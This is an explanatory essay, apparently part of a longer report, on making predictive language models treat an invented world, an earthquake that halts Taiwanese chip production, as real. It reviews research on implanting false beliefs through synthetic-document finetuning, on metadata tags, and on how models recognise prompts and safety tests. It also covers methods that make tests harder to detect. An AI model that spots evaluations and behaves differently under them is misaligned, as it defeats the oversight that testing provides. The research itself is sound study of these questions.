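Documents can also agree too closely. Real authors know different things at different times, so early reports give different casualty figures, and a forum user may get the date wrong. If a bulletin, a profit warning and a forum thread all use the phrase "shifted the foundations of several plants", the obvious explanation is that one person wrote all three. Facts that every author would know should match, but wording and guesses should vary.

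Writing such a set is laborious, and each document can introduce mistakes. Hubinger and colleagues consider having a second AI generate the observations, which could remove inconsistencies if that AI is good enough. But the predictor may then detect that an AI produced the observations and start to predict that AI instead of the world. They also propose conditioning on a second model's classification, for example that a picture contains a dog, so that the user doesn't have to supply a picture that might contain errors.

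Agreement can also help check the model's output. Jermyn proposes sampling several versions of the alignment textbook, each from a slightly different imagined history, and comparing them. As with documents from a single forger, agreement between the versions is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, because one model wrote them all and could repeat the same mistake in each.

### Training on documents instead of prompting with them

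A prompt has room for a limited number of documents, while training can use tens of thousands, each as a separate text. A user who trains the predictor on agreeing documents is trying to change the prior odds in the odds formula before writing any prompt.

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, describe how to do this. (An LLM is a large language model, and fine-tuning is further training of a finished model.) Sutradhar and Roger later adapted their way of producing documents. For the earthquake, the whole procedure would run as follows:

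1. Describe a world in which the earthquake stopped production for years, and list the key facts.
2. Have a language model write documents of many types that mention those facts, such as insurance reports or trade magazines.
3. Have the model criticise and rewrite every document to make it more realistic and more consistent with the description.
4. Train the target model to predict these documents, as though they were more of the ordinary text it first learned from.
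5. Test whether the model now behaves as though the earthquake had happened.

Wang and colleagues mostly used 40,000 documents per claim. They originally reported that the rewriting step greatly strengthened belief, but two months later they found that a bug had kept the description of the world from the model that wrote the first drafts, so some drafts contradicted it. Once they fixed the bug, rewriting helped only modestly.

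In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied more closely which features of the documents matter. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an assistant from Meta. Consistency with the described world and clear, direct statements of the claim made a large difference, while realism mattered much less. Whether the documents were attributed to famous institutions, invented ones or nobody had no strong effect. This differs from the experiments with conflicting tables in a prompt, where models favoured government agencies over private individuals.

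Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different instructions had produced them. More variety barely changed the model's answers to direct questions about the claim, but it greatly improved its reasoning about indirect consequences. Anyone who wants research from a world without Taiwanese chips needs the model to reason well about such consequences. The model usually came to believe a claim with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and adding more helped most with the least plausible claims. A full set of 40,000 cost about $80 to generate.

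### How the implanted claims held up

Wang and colleagues define a model as believing a claim if it acts consistently with that claim in many situations. They tested for this with multiple-choice and open questions. In their strictest test, they showed the model descriptions of the true world and the false one side by side and asked which was more likely to be real.

Slocum and colleagues added less direct tests. After training a model on the false claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F), they asked it to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To challenge the model, they told it in one test that its recent training had included something false, and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns of conversation.

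For Slocum and colleagues, belief also depends on how a model represents a claim internally, since training might teach it to act as if the claim were true without believing it. They examined this with probes, simple classifiers that learn to separate true statements from false ones. Their strictest probe looked for a single pattern that would identify implanted falsehoods as well as ordinary ones. They ran this test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, with twenty false claims of four kinds:

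| Kind of claim | Example | When challenged | Strictest probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Mostly held | Detected none |
| Event before the end of the data | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV tour in 2022 | Mostly held | Detected two of five |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Detected |
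| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Fragile | Detected |

The models often defended plausible claims by citing details from the invented world. Longer reasoning made little difference. In tests, Qwen3-32B, which reasons at length before it answers, switched sides during its reasoning in 10 per cent of cases or fewer.

The results can be uneven. Wang and colleagues' model used a false inverse cube law of gravity to solve a physics problem, but identified the law as false when given both the true and false descriptions. A user who tested the model only on the physics problem would have overestimated the strength of its belief. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, which replicates some of this work, argues that measurement is the main difficulty, because language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs.

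Slocum and colleagues compared training with prompting. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote twenty prompts designed to make each false claim convincing, and the researchers kept the most effective one. Prompted models used most claims in practical tasks about as readily as trained ones, but often abandoned them when challenged. Adding the prompt to an already trained model did not reliably help, and it made blatant falsehoods less convincing. A base model might treat a set of agreeing documents quite differently.

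The good results for recent events probably overstate how well the method would work for the Taiwan earthquake. Both groups chose newsworthy true events and implanted duller alternatives. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a passenger plane that really crashed in South Korea lands safely. The false version of the earthquake story, by contrast, is more sensational than the truth. Some of the duller alternatives were plausible to models before any training. Models also often declined to answer questions about recent events, and the researchers left these refusals out of the scores.

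Plausibility also mattered within the categories. Before training, Slocum and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to measure how much probability the model gave to each false claim. These probabilities predicted fairly well how successful the training would be, with an r² near 0.6 on most tests (1 would be a perfect prediction). Training therefore makes an improbable condition easier to believe, but its original improbability still matters.

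Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid a separate training run for every claim. They put a labelled statement of the assumed fact before each training document, so that the model would learn to accept whatever fact a user later put in that field. Training on many different facts helped most. On simple questions about facts it had never seen, the model's belief rate rose from 9 per cent before training to 65 per cent after 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000. Adding more documents about the same facts helped less. In a smaller experiment with 40 training facts, the rate was 21 per cent with one document per fact, 28 per cent with 100 and 32 per cent with 500. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which may have made them easier. When repeatedly contradicted, even the best models abandoned the fact more often than models trained on a single claim.

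Training on a single false claim can make a model worse at recognising fiction. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether 24 real things and 24 fictional ones were real, including Hogwarts and an invented river called the Ondari. Models trained on one false claim lost much of their ability to tell the two groups apart, while the model trained on many labelled facts kept most of it. A predictor that accepts the earthquake as real because it has become worse at recognising fiction may also accept a novelist's account of what happened next.

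Slocum and colleagues also found that, as a side effect, their models tended to mention the implanted claim in answers to unrelated questions. Mixing in an equal number of ordinary web pages reduced this, as did putting a short tag at the start of each synthetic document and not training the model to predict the tag. The documents also used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, and asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often revealed the claim. So in the earthquake example, a trade magazine published two years later should treat the shutdown as old news.

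### Does training work like evidence?

An ideal predictor should become suspicious if thousands of strangely similar documents about one earthquake turn up in its training data. Slocum and colleagues tested an extreme case by opening every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened belief in blatant falsehoods, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. Even a longer notice that explained which parts were false made little difference. The models easily recognised the documents as untrustworthy when asked directly.

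This is hard to reconcile with Bayes' rule. A reader who treated the notice as evidence would learn that somebody was producing fake documents, but very little about earthquakes. The odds formula is therefore a poor guide to how training affects current models, though it is useful for prompts. Users who train a model can apparently put less effort into realism than users who write prompts.

In a related experiment with a different outcome, Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations with instructions to pretend that a false claim was true. Without those instructions, the model stopped acting as though it believed the claim. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. If so, training documents that read like fiction or a game might teach a predictor to continue the fiction or game.

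These tests mainly examined how assistants answer questions and perform tasks. None measured whether a predictor applies the condition when it writes other kinds of documents, which is what its users most want to know. Training on 40,000 documents about an earthquake will make a model better at writing more of them, whether or not it treats the earthquake as real. A more informative test would be to give the trained model an engineering paper that never mentions the earthquake and see whether its continuation assumes that chips are scarce.

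### Removing the contradictions

Hubinger and colleagues mention the opposite approach of deleting from the original training data whatever makes the condition implausible. The data itself would then establish the condition, and the predictor would have less reason to infer a strange explanation.

Pages written before the earthquake can't contain reports that it didn't happen, so the user would have to delete material relevant to the long shutdown. This would include accounts of factories that reopened soon after earlier earthquakes, engineering studies of how to protect factories, and insurers' estimates of repair times. Adding synthetic documents leaves all of this in place. The Qwen model trained on the baking claim still retained the fact that 350°F was common advice, but rejected that advice. Filtering could prevent the model from learning the conflicting facts, but it has to happen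 before the main training, so each new condition could require a new model. Synthetic documents need only a short additional training run on an existing model.

Hubinger and colleagues warn that the model may start to predict the filter. Filtering is part of the camera, the process that turns the world into training data, and a good predictor learns how its camera works. It could infer from the missing pages that chip factories take years to repair, or that they recover quickly and somebody removes the pages showing this. Traces of the deleted pages, such as replies to a missing article or production figures that recover a month after an earthquake, would favour the second explanation.

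A predictor that had learned to expect the filter could produce very misleading text. It might write as if the Taiwanese factories had reopened within weeks but leave out the reopening, as the filter would. The user would read about an earthquake and see no mention of repairs, followed by engineering papers in which chips were plentiful.

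## Attaching dates, web addresses and other metadata

A less drastic change than filtering the training pages is to keep them all and label each with its origin. These labels are metadata, or data about a document, such as its web address, date or author. Hubinger and colleagues suggest using metadata to make several rival explanations of a document less likely at once. If a post carries the address of a research forum and a date in 2030, the predictor should be less likely to treat it as a parody on some other site or as a present-day author's idea of the future.

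How much a label helps depends on whether the model learned from labelled documents in the first place.

### Typed labels and trained tags

Suppose a user types a news agency's web address and a date above the earthquake report, and gives the text to a model trained on plain, unlabelled pages. Its training data included many web addresses, but only ones that authors had chosen to write in the text, in lists of links, emails, footnotes and the occasional novel that reproduces a news page. A novelist can type the same line, so the address is just one more feature of the news format.

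Suppose that software recorded the web address of each training page it downloaded and added that address to the training text. Authors don't control this label, so even if a novelist writes a different address into a story, the software still records the site where the story appeared. Over billions of pages, the model can learn that a news agency published the text labeled with its address, and that text labeled with a fan-fiction site's address is fiction, however closely it imitates news. A label added to training documents in this way is a *tag*.

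The two prompts may look identical and differ only in what the model learned about the label. Hubinger and colleagues contrast an article observed at nytimes.com with a text that merely contains the words "New York Times", and note that the first, stronger condition is hard to impose on current models.

### How rare mislabelling has to be

On its own, the invented earthquake report left the odds of a genuine report against fiction at 1:50. Suppose that 5 per cent of genuine reports like it carry one particular news agency's address, and let m be the share of comparable fictional texts that carry the same address. The new odds are then

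(1:50) × 0.05/m.

The table compares two values of m with a typed dateline, a line in the text itself that names the agency and the date. All the frequencies are invented.

| Label | Among genuine reports | In fiction | Likelihood ratio | New odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, mislabelling very rare | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100,000 | 5,000 | 100:1 |
| Tag, mislabelling more common | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 1:1 |
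| Typed dateline | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 | 2 | 1:25 |

When mislabelling is very rare, the predictor continues the text as a genuine report about 99 per cent of the time. This one tag raises the odds of a genuine report five times as much as the bulletin, profit warning and forum thread would together, even if those three documents were independent. With the typed dateline, the predictor writes fiction 25 times out of 26. To reach odds of 10:1 in favour of a genuine report, the user needs a tag that appears on no more than 1 in 10,000 fictional texts.

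Software errors account for only part of m. Some newspapers print short stories and some serious magazines run April Fools' pages, so even perfectly accurate tags would leave some fiction under most news addresses. It is better to choose a source that hardly ever publishes fiction or satire, even if it accounts for few of the genuine reports. A source with 1 per cent of the genuine reports and 1 in a million of the fictional texts has a likelihood ratio of 10,000, twice that of the best tag in the table.

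The calculation accounts only for the possibility that the report is fiction. If a government had misled the agency about why the factories closed, the false report would have the same web address as a true one.

### Where to put the tag

Hubinger and colleagues favour a tag design suggested by Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds. Each tag contains the document's web address and date, in random order, between special opening and closing markers. The software inserts the tag at a random point in each document.

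Because the tag's position is random, the model learns to predict the tag from the text before it as well as the text that follows a tag. If tags always came first, it would learn only the second. A user can therefore place the opening marker after the earthquake report and let the model fill in the address. If it fills in the address of a fan-fiction site, the prompt has failed, and the user knows this before generating any engineering papers. Sampling the tag many times gives an estimate of how the model divides its probability between news and fiction.

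Because the order is random, the user can supply either item and let the model predict the other. For example, a user could set the date to successive years and see which addresses the model predicts. If the addresses change from news agencies to fiction sites once the date passes the end of the training data, the model probably treats reports from the future as fiction. This is a more direct check than asking the model whether a document is real, because it uses the same predictions that produce the continuation.

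Existing tag-trained models mostly lack this ability. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the web address before each document but didn't train the model to predict it, because early trials suggested that training it to do so slightly hurt performance. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a large open model, describes tags that give the type of content, language, domain and source. The model learned to predict both the tags and the text at first, and later only the text. But because every tag came before the text, the model could only learn how common each kind of source was and got no practice in recognising a source from its writing.

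There is a way around this, which Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, used with one of the first large language models to learn from tags. Their model had 1.63 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and its training text carried "control codes" such as Wikipedia, Horror or Reviews. To find the likely source of a text x, they measured how probable the text was under each code c and applied Bayes' rule:

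P(c | x) ∝ P(x | c) · P(c).

The researchers gave every source the same prior probability, P(c), because the true proportions favoured the largest sources too heavily. The ranking therefore shows which source fits the text best, not which one most probably published it. It was also very sensitive to small changes in the text. For "Global warming is a lie." the top three sources were Reddit forums for unpopular opinions, conspiracies and science. Without the full stop, a forum for simple explanations came first and the conspiracy forum dropped out of the top three.

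Keskar and colleagues warn that source attribution does not measure whether a text is true. The same applies to a tag that the model fills in. A news agency's address shows that the model predicts an agency published the report. This largely tells the user whether the model is treating the report as fiction, but it is little help in judging whether the model is treating it as deceptive.

### Keeping the training tags genuine

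Because so much depends on m, Hubinger and colleagues advise developers to commit in advance to making every training tag as genuine as they can, and to make the commitment as obvious to the model as possible. Otherwise the model may assign some probability to someone having deliberately mislabelled a future document. The researchers leave open how to make the commitment obvious. A developer could publish the rule in pages that the model will learn from, but the tags themselves would presumably be stronger evidence.

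The commitment rules out putting a news agency's tag on synthetic documents, which should have a tag of their own. Suppose a developer has 40,000 synthetic documents about the Taiwan earthquake and gives them all the agency's tag to make them more convincing. If the training data contain ten million comparable fictional texts, and the model recognises the synthetic documents as inventions, then about 1 in 250 fictional texts now carries the tag. The likelihood ratio falls to 12.5 and the odds to 1:4, so the tag is weaker evidence for every later condition the developer uses it to support.

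The user, however, has to break the rule, because no agency ever published the earthquake report and its tag in the prompt is therefore false. Hubinger and colleagues think this should be harmless as long as false tags never appear in training. The model learns how its camera produces the training data, a process in which the tags are right and which doesn't include the prompt. If the model predicts what would follow the tagged report in the training data, it should treat the tag as though the collection software had attached it.

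This depends on the model having learned to predict only the text in its training data. It might instead have learned to predict any text that looks like the training data, wherever it occurs, including prompts with false tags. If the model has also learned that users forge tags in prompts, it may discount them.

Engineers can at least keep forged tags out of the training data by having the software that collects web pages turn any tag markers inside a page into ordinary characters. The only working tag is then the one the software adds, which gives the address of the site hosting the page. Without this step, when somebody publishes a set of prompts with forged tags, the model will train on text that people wrote to test chatbots but that carries news agencies' tags.

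### Dates the model has never seen

The running example needs a date after the end of the training data, which is the hardest kind of date to make believable. A predictor can treat such a date as evidence of a real future document, or of a present-day text that claims to come from the future. In January 2023, Hubinger and colleagues thought that models mostly did the latter. GPT-3.5, for instance, tended to use "today" to mean the actual present even when they told it to write from a future date.

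They also ran an informal test on text-davinci-002, the older GPT-3.5 model that accepted snowy weather in New York in July. They changed the dates on excerpts from newspaper articles and asked the model whether each excerpt was authentic. It often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date, even if nothing else in the text pointed to a particular year. But it was inconsistent, and might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. It also accepted an article with an odd-numbered year as its date that described the Democrats' success in the midterm elections, which the United States holds only in even-numbered years.

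The test is now mainly of historical interest. It used typed dates and a model that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. The missed elections and seasons suggest that the model wasn't comparing the date with the content at all. It may have treated later dates as suspect because it crudely associated distant years with science fiction. Hubinger and colleagues concluded only that they "weakly believe" GPT-3.5 treats text about the future as fiction.

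Trained date tags have a problem with future dates. Every correctly dated document in the training data was written before collection stopped, so any later date must be a mistake, such as one from a web server with a wrong clock or from software that recorded a novel's setting as its publication date. A model could learn from such cases that a future date means an error or a story. In the odds formula, the share of genuine training documents with that date is zero, so the tag would count against the report.

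Removing the errors helps, but then the model has no examples of future dates and must extrapolate from the pattern that documents with later tags describe later events. It may be able to do this, because it can't infer exactly when collection stopped and developers often train an existing model further on newer data. The model could therefore still assign some probability to a document from next year.

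Hubinger and colleagues also suggest training on documents in order of date, so that the model would always be predicting text newer than any it had trained on, as it must later do for the user. The drawback is that the next document is usually only minutes or days newer, so the model gets little practice in predicting several years ahead. The developer could leave larger gaps, but there would be few of them to learn from. This is a reason to date the earthquake a few months after the end of the training data rather than in the next decade.

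### What tags change in practice

Researchers who train models with tags have mostly done so to make learning more efficient. Gao and colleagues trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For the first 90 per cent of training, each document came with the name of its website. The last 10 per cent had no tags, so that the model would also work without them. The model averaged 56.7 on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, against 55.7 for a model trained on the same amount of untagged text. A model trained on untagged text needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7.

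When Gao and colleagues replaced every address with a random string, the average was again 56.7, so the gain doesn't show that the model understood what the addresses meant. The improvement apparently came from marking which documents belonged together. With random strings, a user could still select a source by its string, but couldn't make up a new address and expect the model to understand it.

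A tag can clearly change genre and style. When the CTRL model continued the words "A knife" under the Horror code, it wrote about a scream and a spider. Under the Reviews code, it wrote "A knife is a tool and this one does the job well." A user wants much the same effect from a tag on the earthquake report, whose opening words fit both news and a thriller.

Keskar and colleagues also made up CNN web addresses that differed only in the year. Each included the date 20 September and a few words about a US president meeting the British prime minister. For 2007 the model wrote about Bush and Blair, for 2014 about Obama and Cameron, and for 2018 about Trump and May. But Blair had left office in June 2007, and the 2018 article announced a first meeting between Trump and May, who had already met in January 2017. So a date tag can produce names from roughly the right period without making the rest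 of the story accurate.

Gao and colleagues compared typed labels with trained tags. They made up a suitable web address for each of the ten tests, such as www.factquizmaster.com, and typed it before the questions. The untagged model's score rose from 55.7 to 55.8 and the tag-trained model's from 56.7 to 57.2, but these are small differences from single training runs. The choice of address mattered more when the model saw no worked examples first. On one test of common sense, the tag-trained model scored 53.6 after the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, and 60.9 after that of a trivia website. Typing Wikipedia's address made both models' output less toxic, although the reduction was larger in the tag-trained model.

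*MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) separated the two effects more carefully. They trained models from scratch on the same news articles, with or without a tag giving the web address, country and continent. They then gave both kinds of model the same tags and asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census. For 1,700 pairs of countries and questions, they measured how often the model's scores moved towards the right answer in both countries.

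| Model size | No tags in training | Tags in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.04% | 7.78% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.36% | 24.13% |

Training with tags helped, but most of the effect came from typing the label in the prompt. This weakens the case for trained tags less than it seems to, because the labels named the country in plain English, and a model needs no special training to connect the word "Japan" with Japanese institutions. A user who types a news agency's address, by contrast, wants the model to infer that the text is real, which the words of the address can't convey. On the simpler measure of accuracy for one country at a time, models with tags in training and labels in the prompt beat models with neither by 6.7 points at the smaller size and 9.2 at the larger, but that comparison combines the effects of the tags and the labels.

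### Does a tag affect what the model treats as true?

A model can imitate the style of a reliable source without giving that source's claims more weight. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, designed an experiment to separate imitating a source from trusting it. They replaced the names in questions about famous people with random strings, so "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. The training data also included definitions saying whom each string stood for, and each definition began with one of two tags. One tag marked reliable definitions, which always agreed with the answers to the questions, and the other marked unreliable ones, which never did. The tags were also random strings, so the model could learn their meaning only from this pattern.

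The researchers then trained the model on new definitions without any questions. When they tested it afterwards, it used the new definitions with the reliable tag more than the others, although the tag was the only difference. It had learned from the earlier data which tag marked reliable definitions. The effect was small but consistent over 20 runs, and it first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters.

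The researchers also varied how reliable the tags were. When the reliable tag was right only half the time, it had no effect. When it was right 95 per cent of the time, the model relied more on false definitions with the reliable tag than on true ones with the unreliable tag. Both results agree with the odds calculation, in which a tag's effect depends on how often it accompanied true statements in training, so a reliable tag can make a false statement more believable. But on one kind of question, definitions with a completely new tag did better than those with the reliable tag. This doesn't fit the calculation, and the researchers couldn't explain it. The experiment also concerns what a model learns in further training, not how it processes a prompt.

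Sutradhar and Roger come closer to the user's situation, since they trained a model to accept any fact in a labelled field and then tested it with new false facts in the prompt. That field is an unusual trained tag, because most of the facts in it were false. But every document about a fact agreed with it, so the model could learn that the text after the tag is written as if the fact were true. The researchers mixed in some true facts so that the tag wouldn't become a sign of falsehood. They also added ordinary instructions with an empty or irrelevant tag so that the model would ignore the tag when it didn't bear on the question. Apparently a tag's content needn't be true, as long as the tag is reliably related to the text that follows.

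To check whether the model internally represented the facts as false, the researchers used a method that translates a network's intermediate states into words, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". False facts in the tag produced many such words in the original model, but in the trained model they produced no more than true facts did. When the same false statements appeared in the prompt without the tag, the trained model's count was lower than the original's but still above the near-zero level it reached with the tag. This is good evidence that training gave the tag an effect that typed text lacks, at least in a model with 8 billion parameters, although a network could represent doubt in ways that a list of words would miss.

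A test closer to the running example would give the earthquake report to a base model trained with real web addresses, first under a news agency's address and then under a fiction site's, and count how many continuations read as news in each case.

### Missing and contradictory tags

A model that has learned to rely on tags can do worse without them. When Gao and colleagues tagged every document until the end of training, the model's average score on untagged questions fell to 50.3, so they left the tags out of the last 10 per cent of training.

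Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models on strings of symbols from 32 artificial grammars and found a subtler version of the problem. Half the training strings had tags identifying the grammar that produced them. The researchers then gave the models the beginnings of new strings without tags and counted how often the models completed them grammatically.

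| Symbols in the prompt | No tags in training | Full tags in training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 83% |

A tag-trained model has to work out a missing tag before it can use what it learned about each source. For a prompt x, a continuation y and possible tags j, its prediction is

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, j) · P(j | x),

where the sum runs over all the tags. Training with tags makes P(y | x, j) easier to learn, but gives the model less practice at P(j | x), which is the step that decides between news and fiction. Someone who gives such a model a short, untagged report may therefore get worse results than with an ordinary model. The random placement of tags that Hubinger and colleagues favour might prevent this, since the model would have to practise predicting tags from text. Higuchi and colleagues always put theirs first and didn't train the model to predict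 them. Their grammars are also far simpler than English, where a single sentence often reveals its genre.

A tag that doesn't fit the text can produce output that mixes features of both. Keskar and colleagues gave their model the control code for an American politics forum and a title in French, a pairing they hadn't found in its training data. The model continued in French but kept the forum's layout and invented a link to a discussion there. In training, labels that contradict the text can have surprisingly little effect, as Slocum and colleagues found when they marked their synthetic documents as false. A mismatch matters more in a prompt, because an ideal predictor weighs the tag against every sentence that follows it.

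Some contradictions are easy to overlook. The earthquake report mentions a statement on Thursday, so its date tag should fall on a Thursday or soon afterwards. The words in a full web address also affect what the model writes. When Keskar and colleagues used an address in CNN's style section, they got an article about George Clooney's acting career, and when they changed only the section to politics, they got one about his political views. An address in the books section would suggest that the earthquake report comes from a novel.

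Text that reads like fiction can outweigh even the best tag. Suppose the news agency's tag has raised the odds of a genuine report to 100:1, and the user then adds a sentence about what the economy minister was secretly thinking. If such sentences are 100,000 times as common in fiction as in news, the odds fall to 1:1,000. The tag could still be correct, since the agency may have published an extract from a forthcoming thriller. In that case, the continuation would describe the minister's thoughts for a few more paragraphs and then give the book's title, publisher and price.

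## What realism cannot change

Even a flawless news report with the right tag can fail, because the predictor may treat it as something a user wrote or as something a powerful AI arranged to exist.

### When the predictor recognises a prompt

A predictor that recognises the earthquake report as a prompt may extend the prompt, perhaps by adding a second invented report or a list of instructions. Hubinger and colleagues point out that users can't avoid this by training the condition into the model instead. They still have to ask the trained model a question, and it can predict a longer version of that question.

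The model's own output can also reveal that a document isn't genuine, because it becomes part of the text that the model continues. An engineering paper may open with a paragraph the user wrote carefully, but a few pages later the model has written nearly all of it.

The GPT-3.5 essay that credited "an AI writer" shows how this could matter. When asked for the author's name at the top of the page, the model had given a human one, so the article may have convinced it that an AI was writing. Or articles that name their author in the last line may mostly be written by AIs. Hubinger and colleagues could reproduce the result on the same day but not later, even at temperature zero, so someone had probably changed the model since.

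If the first explanation is right, small clues could add up quickly. Suppose the odds are 1,000 to 1 that a human engineer is writing the paper, and that each paragraph the model generates is twice as likely if the author is an AI. Ten paragraphs multiply the odds of an AI author by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which makes the two possible authors about equally likely. After that, the model may predict what an AI would write about chips, no matter how human the opening seemed.

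This wouldn't happen to a model that couldn't tell its own output from human writing. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that models will generally reach that point, because they expect recognising human writing to be easier than imitating it.

### Filtering prompts and leaving things out

One proposed remedy is to train a second model, called a discriminator, to tell genuine documents from prompts, and use it as a filter. The user generates many versions of the earthquake report and gives the predictor only those the discriminator classifies as genuine.

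The discriminator has to be at least as good at detecting prompts as the predictor is. If the discriminator has learned how news agencies write but little about earthquakes, the reports that pass will have the right style, but some may have the tremor reaching Japan sooner than it could have. A predictor that has learned how fast seismic waves travel will detect this error as easily as it would have without the filter. Using a copy of the predictor as the discriminator would remove the mismatch, but the copy might reject every version.

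A predictor might still recognize a realistic fake because some things are much easier to check than to make. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. A computer can multiply two proposed factors in a fraction of a second, but finding them is vastly harder. If someone in the predicted future had found the factors, a document from that future could include them and the predictor could check them, but the user couldn't supply them. Few reports about chip factories contain prime factors, so a more likely example is a seismological institute's digital signature, which is also easy to check but hard to forge.

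The user can leave out details that are easy to check and impossible to fake, but their absence may itself reveal the prompt, and this risk grows with the number of documents. If one in five genuine pages about the earthquake contains such a detail, a single page without one is unremarkable. But the probability that 20 independent genuine pages would all lack one is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 in 87. A prompt would always lack such details, so their absence from all 20 pages multiplies the odds that the pages are a prompt rather than a genuine collection by about 87. Adding documents to rule out fiction can therefore make it more obvious that somebody is prompting the model.

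### How well models recognise tests

Safety testing provides the best measurements of a similar ability. Companies and research institutes test whether assistants misbehave in invented situations, but the results may mean little if an assistant realises it is being tested. According to OpenAI, this awareness has already affected some results. Like someone writing about an imaginary earthquake, a tester has to invent a situation that a model will treat as real.

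For *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of ordinary use, including chats and programming sessions. They showed them to 12 models and asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether the requester seemed to have a genuine need for the output. They calculated how often a model gave a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen transcript of ordinary use. Guessing would score 0.5 on this measure, and perfect recognition would score 1.

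The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For each of the three companies with closed models, the newest model scored highest in its family. Anthropic's scores rose from 0.76 to 0.89, OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83 and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87. In an earlier benchmark by Needham and others, which used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, models scored up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 on tasks in which the model acts as an agent. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable because the transcripts and questions differ.

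Li and colleagues had six models write the assistant's side of ordinary conversations and then judge how closely one another's resembled real use. All the judges rated Claude Opus 4.5's conversations the most realistic. Which model wrote a conversation accounted for 11.25 per cent of the variation in the scores, although it should have made no difference. The effect remained even when another model rewrote up to the last nine messages. So if someone has a language model write their documents, its style can influence whether the text seems real, even after the most recent part has been replaced.

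Asking a model whether something is a test may make it more suspicious. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5.2, when asked directly, classified 99.99 per cent of transcripts from one set of tests for deceptive behaviour as tests. While the model was taking those tests, its reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in only 26.8 per cent of cases, compared with 0.018 per cent in ordinary use.

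Nearly all of these models are assistants whose developers trained them on tasks that resemble tests. In some cases, this training apparently made them more suspicious. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of openly expressed suspicion rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. The experiments show that a network can detect a made-up situation, but not what a pure predictor would do with that information.

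### What makes a test more realistic

The most successful method uses as little invented material as possible. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message and had a model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12 per cent of the resulting conversations as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of untouched conversations. It correctly identified 98.9 to 100 per cent of conventional tests, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

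Programming sessions were harder to imitate because the assistant keeps using tools, for example to open files, and another model had to make up the results. Williams and colleagues gave a discriminator based on GPT-5.4 the beginning of a session with two endings, one real and one simulated. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from the right date, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. The rate rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

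This is impressive, but it depended on records of real events, and no such records exist for an earthquake that hasn't happened. The user can copy the format of earlier reports and look up the ministry's name, but the further the condition departs from the real world, the more they have to make up.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried something close to the proposed filter in situations that were entirely invented. In their tests, one model, the auditor, plays the user and simulates the surroundings of the model under test. The procedure at each turn was as follows:

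1. The auditor wrote four versions of its next action.
2. A copy of the tested model criticised each version and explained how to make it more realistic.
3. The auditor revised the version, and the copy chose whichever of the two seemed more like real use. The auditor and the copy then repeated the criticism and revision once.
4. The four winners competed in pairs, and the test continued with the overall winner.

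Afterwards, the tested model compared the whole transcript with one from real use and decided which was more realistic. The table shows how often it chose the test. A model that couldn't tell the two apart would choose the test about half the time.

| Tested model | Ordinary test | With criticism and selection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
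| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The method helped with every model, but all of them still recognised most of the tests. GPT-5.5 hardly ever said during a test that it suspected it was being tested, yet it identified the improved tests 94 per cent of the time. So a continuation that shows no sign of suspicion doesn't prove that the model took the prompt for a genuine document.

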